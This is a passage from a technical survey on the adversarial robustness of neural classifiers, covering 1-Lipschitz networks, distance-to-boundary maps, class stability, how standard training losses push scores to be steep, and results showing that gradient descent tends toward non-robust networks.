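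Béthune and colleagues prove that if this gap between the two classes is larger than some $\varepsilon > 0$, a 1-Lipschitz network exists that makes no errors. The signed distance function has absolute value at least $\varepsilon/2$ on every input that can occur. A network that stays within $\eta < \varepsilon/2$ of it therefore has the right sign on all of these inputs, and if the network is also 1-Lipschitz, it certifies each one at a radius of at least $\varepsilon/2 - \eta$. Their proof uses an approximation theorem for a particular 1-Lipschitz architecture to show that such a network exists.

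They cite evidence that the classes of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, are separable. The evidence comes from finite collections of images, and the classes in any finite collection have a positive gap between them unless the same image appears with two labels. The theorem requires a gap between the classes across all images that could occur. If the classes overlap, no classifier can avoid errors, whatever its Lipschitz constant. Béthune and colleagues argue that even then, 1-Lipschitz networks can come as close as desired to the Bayes classifier's accuracy.

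We still can't write down the ideal score, because the Bayes classifier is unknown. When the boundary is known, though, a network can learn the distances to it directly. Béthune and colleagues built a two-class problem from the fourth stage of the Koch snowflake, a fractal with ever smaller teeth, and calculated the signed distance at 160,000 points. They then trained a 1-Lipschitz network with five layers of 128 units on these distances, using squared error, until the mean absolute error was below 1. They take this as evidence that the constraint allows very jagged boundaries, since it limits only the slope of the score.

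Brau and colleagues note that if a score is smooth and its gradient has length exactly 1 throughout a region around the boundary, then the score equals the signed distance near the boundary. They call such models signed distance classifiers. This can fail if the score isn't smooth. For example, a score on the real line could rise from 0 at the boundary to 0.3 with slope 1, then fall to 0.1 with slope $-1$. Its gradient has length 1 everywhere except at the kink, but the score is only 0.1 at a distance of 0.5 from the boundary.

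### Class stability

Liu and Hansen wanted a measure of stability that applies to the labels themselves, which the Lipschitz constant cannot provide. Their class stability adds up the distances to the boundary over the whole domain $\mathcal{M}$:

$$\mathcal{S}(c) = \int_{\mathcal{M}} h(x)\,dx.$$

It does not depend on how one numbers the classes. It also distinguishes between label maps whose Lipschitz constants are all infinite. Liu and Hansen illustrate this with four ways of dividing the interval from $-1$ to $1$ into two classes. The table compares their published values with the integral, calculated both ways.

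| Labelling of $[-1, 1]$ | Printed value | Edge ignored | Edge counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label changes at 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Label changes at $-1/2$ | 5/4 | 5/4 | 5/8 |
| Label changes at 0, and the single points $\pm 1/2$ have the wrong label | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Label changes at 0 for rational numbers, with the labels reversed for irrational ones | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the label changes only at 0 and the edge of the interval is ignored, the distance to the nearest change is $|x|$, which integrates to 1. If leaving the interval also counts as a change of label, the distance is the smaller of $|x|$ and $1 - |x|$, which integrates to 1/2. The printed values for the first two labellings therefore leave out the edge, although the formal definition includes it. The printed value for the third fits neither convention. The four labellings rank the same under both conventions.

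In the last labelling, every interval contains both classes, so the distance to the boundary is zero everywhere. The distance map is then zero everywhere and cannot separate the classes. An accurate 1-Lipschitz classifier therefore requires a problem whose labels have some stability under small changes to the input.

Shifting the boundary from 0 to $-1/2$ increases class stability because more of the interval is then far from the boundary. Whether this is an improvement depends on where the data are. The integral weights every possible input equally, but real photographs are a tiny fraction of all pixel grids. Von Berg and colleagues therefore define class stability as the expected distance to the boundary under the data distribution.

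The exact distance is very hard to compute for trained networks, so Liu and Hansen propose attacking each image in a dataset, recording the smallest change found that flips its label, and averaging the sizes of these changes. Because this averages over data, it estimates von Berg and colleagues' quantity more directly than the original integral does. The estimate can only be too high, because an attack may miss the smallest change. Liu and Hansen's results on four networks trained on MNIST suggest that VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier, was the most stable.

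### How close networks can get

The distance map is continuous, so the universal approximation theorem applies to it. Under this theorem, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set to within any chosen error, provided that its activation function is continuous and not a polynomial. The ReLU meets both conditions.

Liu and Hansen use this to prove that for every $\varepsilon > 0$, some network predicts the true class of every input more than $\varepsilon$ from the boundary. They choose a network whose scores stay within $\varepsilon/2$ of $H$ everywhere. At an input with $h(x) > \varepsilon$, the true class then scores more than $\varepsilon - \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon/2$ and every other class scores less than $0 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon/2$, so the network predicts the true class.

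The hidden layer may have to be extremely wide. Liu and Hansen also prove the result for networks with at most $d + C + 2$ units per layer, where $d$ is the number of input values and $C$ the number of classes. For CIFAR-10 that is 3,084 units, but the number of layers can then be arbitrarily large. The theorem proves that the network exists, but Liu and Hansen leave open whether it can be computed.

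This theorem guarantees nothing within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary, where the network's labels might change back and forth many times. A second theorem limits how much stability the network loses. It uses a version of class stability that ignores differences of zero volume, such as single points with the wrong label. Under this version, the first, third and fourth labellings in the table are equally stable. The two versions differ little for a network because its scores are continuous. If a class has the strictly highest score at one input, it also has the highest score in a small ball around that input, so only ties can produce isolated labels.

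For any measurable labelling of a closed and bounded domain, and any positive $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, Liu and Hansen prove that there is a network with three properties:

- its class stability is at least that of the true labelling minus $\varepsilon_1$;
- its labels are wrong only on a set of volume less than $\varepsilon_2$;
- it is correct on any finite list of inputs chosen in advance, provided that none of them lies on the boundary.

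The proof keeps the true labels except on inputs within a small distance $\xi$ of the true boundary, where a continuous function connects the labels on either side. An input at distance $r \ge \xi$ from the true boundary is then at least $r - \xi$ from the new boundary. The total loss of stability is therefore at most $\xi$ times the volume of the domain, which is below $\varepsilon_1$ for small enough $\xi$.

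Liu and Hansen then build scores that equal 1 for the true class and 0 for the others everywhere outside the strip except on a set of small volume. They approximate these scores by a network with an error below 1/2. This construction does not use the distance map, and the scores get steeper as the strip gets narrower. The theorem therefore covers only the stability of labels and does not bound the network's Lipschitz constant.

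### Close to a 1-Lipschitz map, but steep

Liu and Hansen remark that $H$ is 1-Lipschitz, so the proof of their first theorem also yields a network that is "stable in the Lipschitz framework". But the universal approximation theorem controls only the size of the error, and a tiny error can have a very steep slope, so a network that approximates $H$ need not be 1-Lipschitz. Separately, they note that training usually does not arrive at $H$.

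For example, take $H$ for the threshold at 1 and add to the second score a zigzag that moves between $-0.01$ and $0.01$ with slopes of $100$ and $-100$. On a bounded interval, a ReLU network with one hidden layer can produce the zigzag exactly, since each unit can supply one kink. The new scores are within 0.01 of $H$ everywhere, but above the threshold the slope of the second score now reaches 101, so the Lipschitz constant is 101. The first theorem's proof works equally well for this network and for one without the zigzag.

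Its labels are nevertheless almost as stable as those of $H$. Suppose every score of a network $F$ is within $\eta$ of the corresponding score of $H$, and let $x$ be an input of class $y$ with $h(x) > 2\eta$. Consider a change $\delta$ with

$$\|\delta\| < h(x) - 2\eta.$$

The changed input still has true class $y$, because $\|\delta\| < h(x)$. Its distance to the boundary is at least $h(x) - \|\delta\|$, which is more than $2\eta$, so the network gives class $y$ a score above $2\eta - \eta = \eta$ and every other class a score of at most $\eta$. The network therefore labels $x$ correctly and keeps that label under every change shorter than $h(x) - 2\eta$. In the example, the label at 1.5 stays the same under any change shorter than 0.48, compared with 0.5 for $H$ itself.

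The trouble is that nobody could certify this from the network's scores and its Lipschitz constant. At 1.5 the margin is about 0.5, and the general formula gives

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt2 \cdot 101} \approx 0.0035,$$

less than a hundredth of the radius that the argument above guarantees. Someone who knew $\eta$ could do much better. The margin $M(x)$ is at most $h(x) + 2\eta$, so the label is safe within $M(x) - 4\eta$, which is about 0.46 here. But $\eta$ is the largest error over all inputs, and to find it one would need to know $H$, and hence the true class of every possible input.

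Liu and Hansen's remark requires an approximation theorem in which the networks themselves are 1-Lipschitz. Such theorems exist for networks that output a single score. For example, *Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions* (2020) proves one for networks with one hidden layer, and *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves one for a class of residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input. With two classes, this repairs the remark completely, because a 1-Lipschitz network within $\eta$ of the signed distance function has a score whose absolute value is at least $h(x) - \eta$, and that absolute value is a valid certified radius.

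With more classes, one can approximate each component of $H$ by its own 1-Lipschitz network, but this guarantees only that each score is 1-Lipschitz, not the whole vector. The margin is at least $h(x) - 2\eta$ and has to be divided by 2, so the certified radius is at least $h(x)/2 - \eta$, about half the true distance.

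## What does ordinary training aim at instead?

Ordinary training either pushes the scores towards fixed target values or rewards a large lead for the true class. The distance map $H$ satisfies neither aim, because its scores shrink to zero at the boundary. Liu and Hansen remark that $H$ is 1-Lipschitz, but add that training usually does not converge to it, because in practice the loss measures how far the scores are from the true labels, not how far the predicted labels are from the true ones. They give no proof or experiment, but the claim is easy to check for the standard losses.

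### The distance map has a high loss

The table compares four score maps on the earlier threshold example, where inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and the class changes at 1. The ramp is a continuous version of the one-hot targets. Its scores are $(1, 0)$ up to 0.99 and $(0, 1)$ from 1.01, and change linearly in between. The shifted ramp has its midpoint at 1.1, so it mislabels the inputs between 1 and 1.1.

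| Score map | Wrong labels | Lipschitz constant | Squared error | Cross-entropy, $\tau = 1$ | Hinge loss, $m = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $H$ | 0% | 1 | 0.333 | 0.484 | 0.5 |
| $10H$ | 0% | 10 | 24.3 | 0.082 | 0.05 |
| Ramp | 0% | 71 | 0.002 | 0.315 | 0.005 |
| Shifted ramp | 5% | 71 | 0.097 | 0.362 | 0.1 |

The shifted ramp has a lower loss than $H$ in all three columns, even though it gets 5% of the labels wrong and is 71 times as steep. Gradient descent started at $H$ would move away from it, because multiplying all of $H$'s scores by 1.5 lowers all three losses.

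### Squared error leads to a jump

The squared error is zero only if the scores equal the one-hot target at every input, so they would have to jump from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ at the threshold. A network with continuous scores cannot jump, but it can get arbitrarily close to zero error by becoming steeper. A map with the one-hot values everywhere except within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold has a Lipschitz constant of at least $\sqrt2/(2\varepsilon)$. Liu and Hansen's general version replaces $\sqrt2$ with $2^{1/p}$ for any $\ell_p$ norm, so the bound always grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

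In the example, a ramp of width $2\varepsilon$ has an average squared error of $\varepsilon/6$. Its Euclidean Lipschitz constant is $L = \sqrt2/(2\varepsilon)$, so the error is about $0.118/L$, and halving it requires doubling $L$.

Liu and Hansen introduced the one-hot map to give a second proof of their first approximation theorem. The proof uses Urysohn's lemma, which provides a continuous function equal to 1 on one closed set and 0 on another.

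A real training set is finite, so if its closest two examples with different labels are a distance $g > 0$ apart, a network can match every target exactly with a finite Lipschitz constant. That constant must be at least $\sqrt2/g$, so a 1-Lipschitz network could match the targets only if $g$ were at least $\sqrt2$. Liu and Hansen expect the smallest distance between classes to shrink as people collect more data, which would raise this lower bound.

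Hinge loss behaves similarly. It reaches zero once the true class leads by $m$ on every training example, and training then has no loss left to reduce. Béthune and colleagues note that an unconstrained network can reach this minimum without any guarantee on the margin, which they define as a distance between inputs. Such a network can build up a lead of $m$ over any distance, however short.

### Cross-entropy has no minimum

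Cross-entropy has no target value for the scores at all. At a point 0.5 from the boundary, $H$ gives the true class 0.5 and the other class 0, so with two classes and $\tau = 1$ the loss is

$$\log(1 + e^{-0.5}) \approx 0.474.$$

For $10H$ the scores are 5 and 0, and the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-5}) \approx 0.0067$. The label is the same as for $H$, but the loss is about seventy times smaller. The loss for $100H$ is smaller still.

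Béthune and colleagues give an example with two training inputs, $-1$ and $1$, whose labels are also $-1$ and $1$. The sign of the score $s(x) = Wx + b$ gives the predicted label. With $b = 0$, the boundary is at 0 and every positive $W$ classifies both inputs correctly. The loss is then $\log(1 + e^{-W})$, which decreases as $W$ grows but never reaches zero, so even this simple training problem has no optimal solution.

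They prove that the same thing happens to any unconstrained network that fits its training set ever more closely. Suppose that the set contains at least two examples with different labels, and that the average cross-entropy tends to zero during training. The loss is never negative, so it must also tend to zero on each example. The score of an example $x_i$ with label $+1$ then tends to $+\infty$, and the score of an example $x_j$ with label $-1$ tends to $-\infty$. The distance between the two inputs stays the same, and the Lipschitz constant $L_t$ at step $t$ satisfies

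$$L_t \ge \frac{|s_t(x_i) - s_t(x_j)|}{\|x_i - x_j\|},$$

so it grows without limit. By the product bound, at least one weight matrix must do so too. The predicted probabilities on the training examples approach 0 or 1, whatever the data are, so Béthune and colleagues conclude that they carry no useful information about how confident one should be.

The proof requires the loss to approach zero, which is impossible if the same input appears with both labels. It also allows the Lipschitz constant to grow very slowly. If two examples with different labels are 1 apart and each has a loss of 0.001, their scores are about 6.9 and $-6.9$, so the constant is at least about 13.8. Reducing both losses to 0.000001 only doubles that lower bound.

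Gradient descent also slows down as the scores grow. The slope of $\log(1 + e^{-s})$ is $-1/(1 + e^s)$, which is about $-0.00005$ at $s = 10$. In the two-input example, Béthune and colleagues found it hard to produce extreme scores with methods that use only gradients. When they used 64-bit numbers and methods that also use second derivatives, training diverged as the theory predicts. They suggest that slow optimisers and 32-bit rounding errors have kept most people from noticing the problem.

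They looked for the same growth in a small convolutional network trained on MNIST. After every pass through the training data, they recorded the largest singular value of any weight matrix. It increased fivefold over 25 passes without levelling off. Validation accuracy was above 98% after the first pass and then stayed between 98.5% and 99.5%, so the growth brought almost no gain in accuracy. The singular value grew with both optimisers tested, but faster with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, than with gradient descent with momentum. This supports the proposition only indirectly, because the largest singular value of one matrix is not the Lipschitz constant of the network.

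### Steep scores and misplaced boundaries

Growing scores do not by themselves make the labels fragile, because multiplying all the scores by the same factor changes neither the boundary nor the certified radius. But steep scores can make the certified radius much smaller than the true one, as in the zigzag example. At a distance of 0.5 from the threshold, the ramp has a margin of 1 and a Lipschitz constant of 71, so the general formula certifies a radius of only 0.01, although the label withstands any change smaller than 0.5.

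A network's predicted labels are fragile only if its decision boundary passes close to the inputs, and a low loss does not rule this out. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (2023) constructs large families of data distributions on which a network can have zero training and validation error, yet almost any small perturbation destabilises it on nearly half of the data. A stable network with the same architecture also minimises the loss on the same data. Infinitely many pairs of accurate networks, one stable and one unstable, have weights that are arbitrarily close. A training algorithm therefore cannot use the value of the loss to determine whether it has found a stable network or an unstable one.

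But the theorem doesn't determine which of them gradient descent tends to find. The linear case, $s(x) = w^\top x + b$, is encouraging. An example with label $y$ and $y\,s(x) \ge 1$ is at least $1/\|w\|$ from the boundary. Among all classifiers that satisfy this condition on every example, the one with the smallest $\|w\|$ therefore keeps the boundary as far as possible from the closest example. Gradient descent on cross-entropy is known to approach this classifier in direction, meaning that the weights keep growing but their proportions converge.

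### Why small weights can mean a fragile network

With a hidden layer, small weights no longer guarantee a distant boundary. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, illustrate this with $d$ training inputs that are all at right angles to each other. Input $x_i$ has the value $\sqrt d$ in coordinate $i$ and zero elsewhere. The first half have label $+1$ and the second half $-1$. They compare two ReLU networks with one hidden unit per example:

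$$N(x) = \sum_{j=1}^d y_j \max\!\left(0,\; \tfrac{2}{d}\,x_j^\top x - 1\right), \qquad N'(x) = \sum_{j=1}^d y_j \max\!\left(0,\; \tfrac{1}{d}\,x_j^\top x\right).$$

Both networks give every training input a score of exactly $+1$ or $-1$, with the correct sign. The sum of the squared weights and biases is $2d + 4$ for $N$ and $d + 1$ for $N'$, so $N'$ is better by the measure that worked for linear classifiers.

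It is much worse in robustness. In $N$, the bias of $-1$ keeps every unit switched off except the one that belongs to the input, and another unit switches on only after a change of at least $\sqrt d/2$. In $N'$, all the other units are exactly at the point of switching on. To attack an input with label $+1$, one adds a little of every input with label $-1$:

$$z = \frac4d \sum_{j > d/2} x_j.$$

The $d/2$ negative units then contribute $-4/d$ each, or $-2$ in total, so the score falls from 1 to $-1$. The length of $z$ is $2\sqrt2$ for every $d$. With $d = 10{,}000$, the training inputs have length 100 and are about 141 apart. A change of length 2.83 flips the label under $N'$, but no change shorter than 50 flips it under $N$.

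### Where gradient descent puts the boundary

Vardi and colleagues then prove that training itself leads to fragile networks. They study networks with one hidden ReLU layer of any width and train them by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The loss is the two-class cross-entropy or the exponential loss $e^{-y s(x)}$. They build on a theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky. Once the training loss is small enough for every example to have the correct label, the direction of the weight vector $\theta$ converges to one that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions, called KKT conditions, of the problem

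$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, s_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for all } i.$$

Satisfying these conditions does not make the weights the smallest possible, even locally. But Vardi and colleagues show that every network that satisfies them is fragile when the data meet three assumptions:

- all $m$ training inputs have length $\sqrt d$;
- each class makes up at least a share $c$ of the examples;
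- the inputs are nearly at right angles, with $m \le \dfrac{d+1}{3(p+1)}$, where $p$ is the largest absolute inner product $|x_i^\top x_j|$ between two different inputs.

A single vector $z$, proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i$, then flips the predicted label of every training input when it is subtracted from inputs with label $+1$ and added to inputs with label $-1$. Its length is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/(c^2 m)}$.

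The proof relies on the KKT conditions, which make each hidden unit's weight vector a weighted sum of training inputs. In units that add to the score, inputs with label $+1$ enter this sum with a plus sign and inputs with label $-1$ enter with a minus sign. In units that subtract from the score, the signs are reversed. Moving a positive example against $\sum_i y_i x_i$ therefore never increases the output of units that add to the score, and it raises the input to units that subtract from it. Vardi and colleagues show that every training example starts with a score of exactly $+1$ or $-1$, and that the available length of $z$ is enough to flip the score's sign.

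If the number of examples is proportional to $d$ and their inner products stay bounded, the length of $z$ stays bounded as $d$ grows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the theorem allows about $\sqrt d$ random inputs on the sphere, and $z$ then has length about $d^{1/4}$. A robust network exists in both settings. If no inner product exceeds $c'd$ in absolute value, for some $c' < 1$, a network with one hidden unit per example labels every example correctly and withstands every change of length up to $\frac{1-c'}{4}\sqrt d$.

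Because $z$ depends only on the data, the same $z$ works for every width and every starting point from which training succeeds. This matches observations that one perturbation can often fool a real network on many images, and that perturbations made for one network often fool others.

The theorem covers only small training sets, so Vardi and colleagues tested larger ones, with up to $d^{1.5}$ random inputs for $d$ between 100 and 1,000. At least 92% of the examples had scores within 10% of the smallest score, and a single perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$ flipped the predicted labels of all of these. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 hidden units made almost no difference. However, the labels were random, so there was no pattern to learn, and training continued far longer than usual, until the loss was below $10^{-30}$.

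### From training examples to new ones

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) shows that a network can be fragile on its training examples even when it has learned something general about the classes. The data come from $k$ clusters, each with one label. The cluster centres $\mu_j$ have length $\sqrt d$, and every input is a centre plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate.

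With a number of examples roughly proportional to $k$, gradient flow reaches a network that labels new inputs accurately, even if there are many more weights than examples. But changes to these inputs much shorter than $\sqrt d$ flip the network's labels, while another network of the same kind withstands changes of length proportional to $\sqrt d$. The attack again depends only on the data distribution.

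Their main assumption is that

$$k\left(\max_{i \ne j}|\mu_i^\top \mu_j| + 4\sigma\sqrt d \ln d + 1\right) \le \frac{d - 4\sigma\sqrt d\ln d + 1}{10}.$$

This condition is hard to meet in realistic dimensions. With centres exactly at right angles and $\sigma = 1$, even two clusters require $d$ to be about 1.4 million. With $\sigma = 1/\sqrt d$ and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the condition allows nine clusters, but the noise has a length of about 1, compared with 55 for the centres. The theorem establishes a tendency in very high dimensions and does not predict how fragile a particular image classifier will be.

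*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies a network with fixed output weights, whose hidden layer is trained by ordinary gradient descent from small random weights. It assumes balanced classes, cluster centres exactly at right angles and noise with $\sigma = 1$. Under these conditions, each hidden unit's weight vector comes to point along a nearly equal average of the cluster centres, whereas a robust network would have separate units for separate clusters. The result holds after a finite number of steps, while convergence to a KKT point can be extremely slow.

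Averaging reduces the robust radius from the order of $\sqrt d$ to the order of $\sqrt{d/k}$. To see why, let $w_+$ be the sum of the $k/2$ centres with label $+1$, let $w_-$ be the sum of the other $k/2$, and take the score

$$s(x) = \max(0, w_+^\top x) - \max(0, w_-^\top x).$$

At a positive centre, the first term is $d$ and the second is 0. Adding $(w_- - w_+)/k$ lowers the first term to $d/2$ and raises the second to $d/2$, which brings the input to the boundary. This change has length $\sqrt{kd}/k = \sqrt{d/k}$.

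For $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 100$, a well-chosen change of length 10 takes a cluster centre to the boundary. Random noise with $\sigma = 1$ has a length of about 100 but typically changes the score by less than a tenth, because it is spread over all directions. The classifier is therefore almost always right on new inputs.

Min and Vidal (2024) conjectured this averaging in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, and Li and colleagues prove it in their setting. As a remedy, Min and Vidal propose replacing the ReLU with a polynomial version, so that the hidden units tend to align with individual cluster centres. The trained classifier is then accurate and withstands attacks up to a constant radius.

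Li and colleagues instead change the labels. If the network learns to tell all $k$ clusters apart, and its answers are then merged into the original two classes, the resulting classifier has a robust radius of the optimal order, $\sqrt d$. They report that more detailed labels also improved robustness in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In these settings, a different activation function or more detailed labels can remove the fragility, so it comes neither from the data nor from gradient descent alone.

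All four papers concern networks with one hidden layer, and their theorems require clusters or examples that are nearly at right angles to one another. Photographs of cats and dogs do not meet this condition. Li and colleagues conjecture that deeper networks combine features in more complicated ways with a similar effect, but their theorem does not cover deeper networks.

### How stable are ordinary networks in practice?

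Liu and Hansen applied their attack-based estimate of class stability to four networks trained on MNIST. The table shows the average Euclidean size of the smallest changes each of four attacks found. The fast gradient sign method takes a step in a single direction, while the other three, DeepFool and two versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), take several steps.

| Network | Weights | Accuracy | Fast gradient sign | DeepFool | PGD | $\ell_\infty$ PGD |
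|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 101,770 | 95.48% | 7.25 | 3.18 | 4.14 | 4.17 |
| Small convolutional | 1,625,866 | 98.67% | 19.65 | 4.28 | 4.92 | 4.95 |
| ResNet18 | 11,181,642 | 97.97% | 5.90 | 3.27 | 4.09 | 4.31 |
| VGG16 | 134,301,514 | 98.8% | 56.00 | 13.74 | 17.30 | 16.70 |

These are all upper bounds, so the smallest number in each row is the most informative, and DeepFool gives the smallest in all four rows. For VGG16, the single-direction attack gives a number four times larger, so a weak attack can make a network look far more stable than it is. The true averages could be well below even the DeepFool numbers.

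Accuracy does not predict these estimates well. VGG16 and the small convolutional network differ by only 0.13 percentage points in accuracy, but their DeepFool estimates differ by a factor of more than three. ResNet18 is 2.5 points more accurate than the fully connected network but has almost the same estimate.

VGG16 has the highest value under every attack, so Liu and Hansen suggest it is the most stable. These values are upper bounds and cannot prove that ranking, because the attacks may have worked less well on VGG16. Extreme scores could cause this, since they make the gradient of the loss tiny and some attacks follow that gradient.

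The numbers are also not comparable with radii for pixel values between 0 and 1. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so two images on that scale are at most $\sqrt{784} = 28$ apart, and an average of 56 would be impossible. Either the pixels had a different scale or the attack produced pixel values outside the permitted range.

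## Could training use the label map itself?

Gradient descent cannot use the label map directly, because the number of wrong labels has zero gradient almost everywhere. Minimising that number in other ways is intractable even for linear classifiers. It would also be an incomplete objective, because many score maps that certify almost nothing make no errors, just like the distance map $H$. Averaging the labels over random noise provides a nonzero gradient and a certificate, but it takes thousands of evaluations per input.

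### The error count is flat

Consider a classifier with one parameter, the threshold $t$. Its score is $s(x) = x - t$, and it predicts class 2 if $x \ge t$ and class 1 otherwise. The training set has three class 1 inputs, at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and three class 2 inputs, at 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8.

| Threshold $t$ | up to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.9 to 1.3 | 1.3 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 1.8 | above 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
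| Wrong labels | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The number of wrong labels jumps at the six inputs and is constant everywhere else. At $t = 0.4$ two labels are wrong, but the slope is zero, so a gradient step leaves $t$ unchanged. The hinge loss with $m = 1$, summed over the six inputs, has slope $-2$ there, so gradient descent correctly moves $t$ to the right.

More data does not solve this. If inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and the true class changes at 1, a classifier with threshold $t$ has an expected share of wrong labels of $|t - 1|/2$, which has a slope. But gradient descent averages the slopes of individual examples, which are zero unless an example lies exactly at the threshold.

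With one parameter, we can try a value of $t$ in each gap between inputs, but with $d$ weights, the number of ways to divide $n$ inputs grows roughly like $n^d$. Linear programming quickly finds a linear classifier that makes no errors if one exists. Otherwise, finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is NP-hard. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) gives this intractability as the reason for using surrogate losses.

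### Zero errors do not single out the distance map

The error count depends only on which score is largest, so $H$, $10H$, $0.01H$ and the steep ramp from the previous section all have zero errors on the threshold problem. Liu and Hansen compare $H$ with the steep one-hot map and note that the two label maps also have the same class stability, since that measure doesn't depend on the size of the scores either.

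Requiring a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 rules out $10H$ and the ramp, but not $0.01H$. At the input 1.5, $H$ has a margin of 0.5 and $0.01H$ has a margin of 0.005, so the certified radius of $0.01H$ is a hundred times smaller. To rank $H$ above $0.01H$, an objective must reward large margins as well as correct labels.

On a finite training set, the count does not even determine the boundary. Every threshold between 0.9 and 1.3 labels all six inputs correctly, including $t = 0.91$, which is only 0.01 from the nearest input.

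### Counting errors within a radius

One way to bring stability into the objective is to count an error at $x$ whenever any point within distance $\varepsilon$ has the wrong label:

$$\max_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}[f(x') \ne y],$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The average of this quantity is the robust error. For the six inputs and $\varepsilon = 0.15$, it is zero only if $t$ is between 1.05 and 1.15. As $\varepsilon$ approaches 0.2, half the gap between the classes, the permitted thresholds shrink towards the midpoint, 1.1.

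The robust error is still a step function of $t$ and has the same value for $H$ and $10H$. Computing it also requires a search over all points near each input. Adversarial training replaces the error with a surrogate loss and uses an attack to search for the worst point. As Brau and colleagues point out, the attack may miss that point, so this method minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. No search is necessary for a 1-Lipschitz score, because the score can fall by at most $\varepsilon$ within the radius. This gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

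If the classes touch, the most accurate labels may not have a lower robust error than less accurate ones. Suppose again that inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and let $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The true threshold, $t = 1$, has a robust error of 10%, because all inputs between 0.9 and 1.1 count as errors. The threshold 1.1 mislabels 5% of inputs, but its robust error is also 10%, from the inputs between 1 and 1.2.

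No classifier can have an error under attack below 10%. Each input $x$ between 0.8 and 1 can be paired with the input $x + 0.2$, which has the other class. An attacker can move both to $x + 0.1$, where the classifier's label is wrong for at least one of them. At least half of the paired inputs therefore count as errors, and the pairs make up 20% of all inputs.

### When a surrogate loss is enough

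A surrogate loss is consistent for plain accuracy if the error rate approaches its minimum whenever the expected loss approaches its own minimum. Let the labels be $y = \pm 1$ and the loss be $\phi(y\,s(x))$, where $\phi(a)$ could be $\max(0, 1 - a)$ for hinge loss or $\log(1 + e^{-a})$ for cross-entropy. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that a convex $\phi$ is consistent exactly when it is differentiable at 0 and $\phi'(0) < 0$.

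The reason is that one can minimise the loss separately at each input. If class $+1$ has probability $\eta$ at $x$, a score of $a$ there has expected loss

$$\eta\,\phi(a) + (1 - \eta)\,\phi(-a).$$

The slope of this function at $a = 0$ is $(2\eta - 1)\,\phi'(0)$. For $\eta > 1/2$ the slope is negative, and since the function is convex, its minimum is at a positive $a$. The best score therefore has the sign of the more probable class.

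The shifted ramp has a lower loss than $H$ but more wrong labels. This does not contradict consistency, which concerns losses that approach the minimum and does not rank two score maps whose losses are both some distance above it.

The guarantee also assumes that training can choose among all functions. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) notes that a smaller family needs an extra condition, which may fail. A Lipschitz constraint can make it fail. Suppose one input of class 1 lies at 0.9 and ten of class 2 lie at 1.1, and the score is $x - t$, with slope fixed at 1. The threshold $t = 1$ classifies every input correctly. But the total hinge loss with $m = 1$ is 9.9 at that threshold and only 1.8 at $t = 0.1$, where the class 1 input is misclassified. An unconstrained score could reach zero loss by becoming ten times steeper. The 1-Lipschitz score can't,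 so minimizing the loss misclassifies one input to gain margin on the other ten. With $m = 0.1$ the loss would be zero at $t = 1$, so the scale of the loss matters much more under the constraint.

### Why convex losses can fail for robust error

Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, prove that no convex loss is consistent for robust error on every data distribution, even if training can find the worst point within the radius. The trouble arises where both labels are equally costly. A convex $\phi$ satisfies

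$$\tfrac12\phi(a) + \tfrac12\phi(-a) \ge \phi(0),$$

so a score of 0 is optimal there. Scores close to 0 are then almost optimal, and they can be slightly positive at one point and slightly negative at the next. The loss hardly changes, but every input nearby now has a wrong label within reach.

Frank and Niles-Weed give an example adapted from Meunier and colleagues. Both classes have the same uniform distribution on a ball of radius $R$, and $\varepsilon = 2R$, so an attacker can move any input to any other. A score of zero everywhere minimises the worst-case loss, and its robust error is 50% if ties go to one class. If the score is instead $1/n$ at the centre and $-1/n$ elsewhere, the loss approaches the same minimum as $n$ grows, but the robust error is 100% for every $n$.

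This example is artificial because no classifier can tell identical classes apart, but convex losses also fail on the threshold problem, where perfect accuracy is possible. The table compares two score maps for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The first jumps from $-1$ to $1$ at the true threshold. The second is $-1$ below 0.9, $0.01$ from 0.9 to 1, $-0.01$ from 1 to 1.1, and $1$ from 1.1 onward.

| | Single jump | Wavering scores |
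|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0% | 10% |
| Robust error | 10% | 20% |
| Worst-case hinge loss | 0.200 | 0.202 |
| Worst-case $\rho$-margin loss, $\rho = 1$ | 0.100 | 0.200 |

The minimum worst-case hinge loss is 0.2, by the same pairing of inputs as above. Replacing 0.01 with ever smaller numbers brings the loss of the wavering scores arbitrarily close to this minimum, but their robust error stays at 20%.

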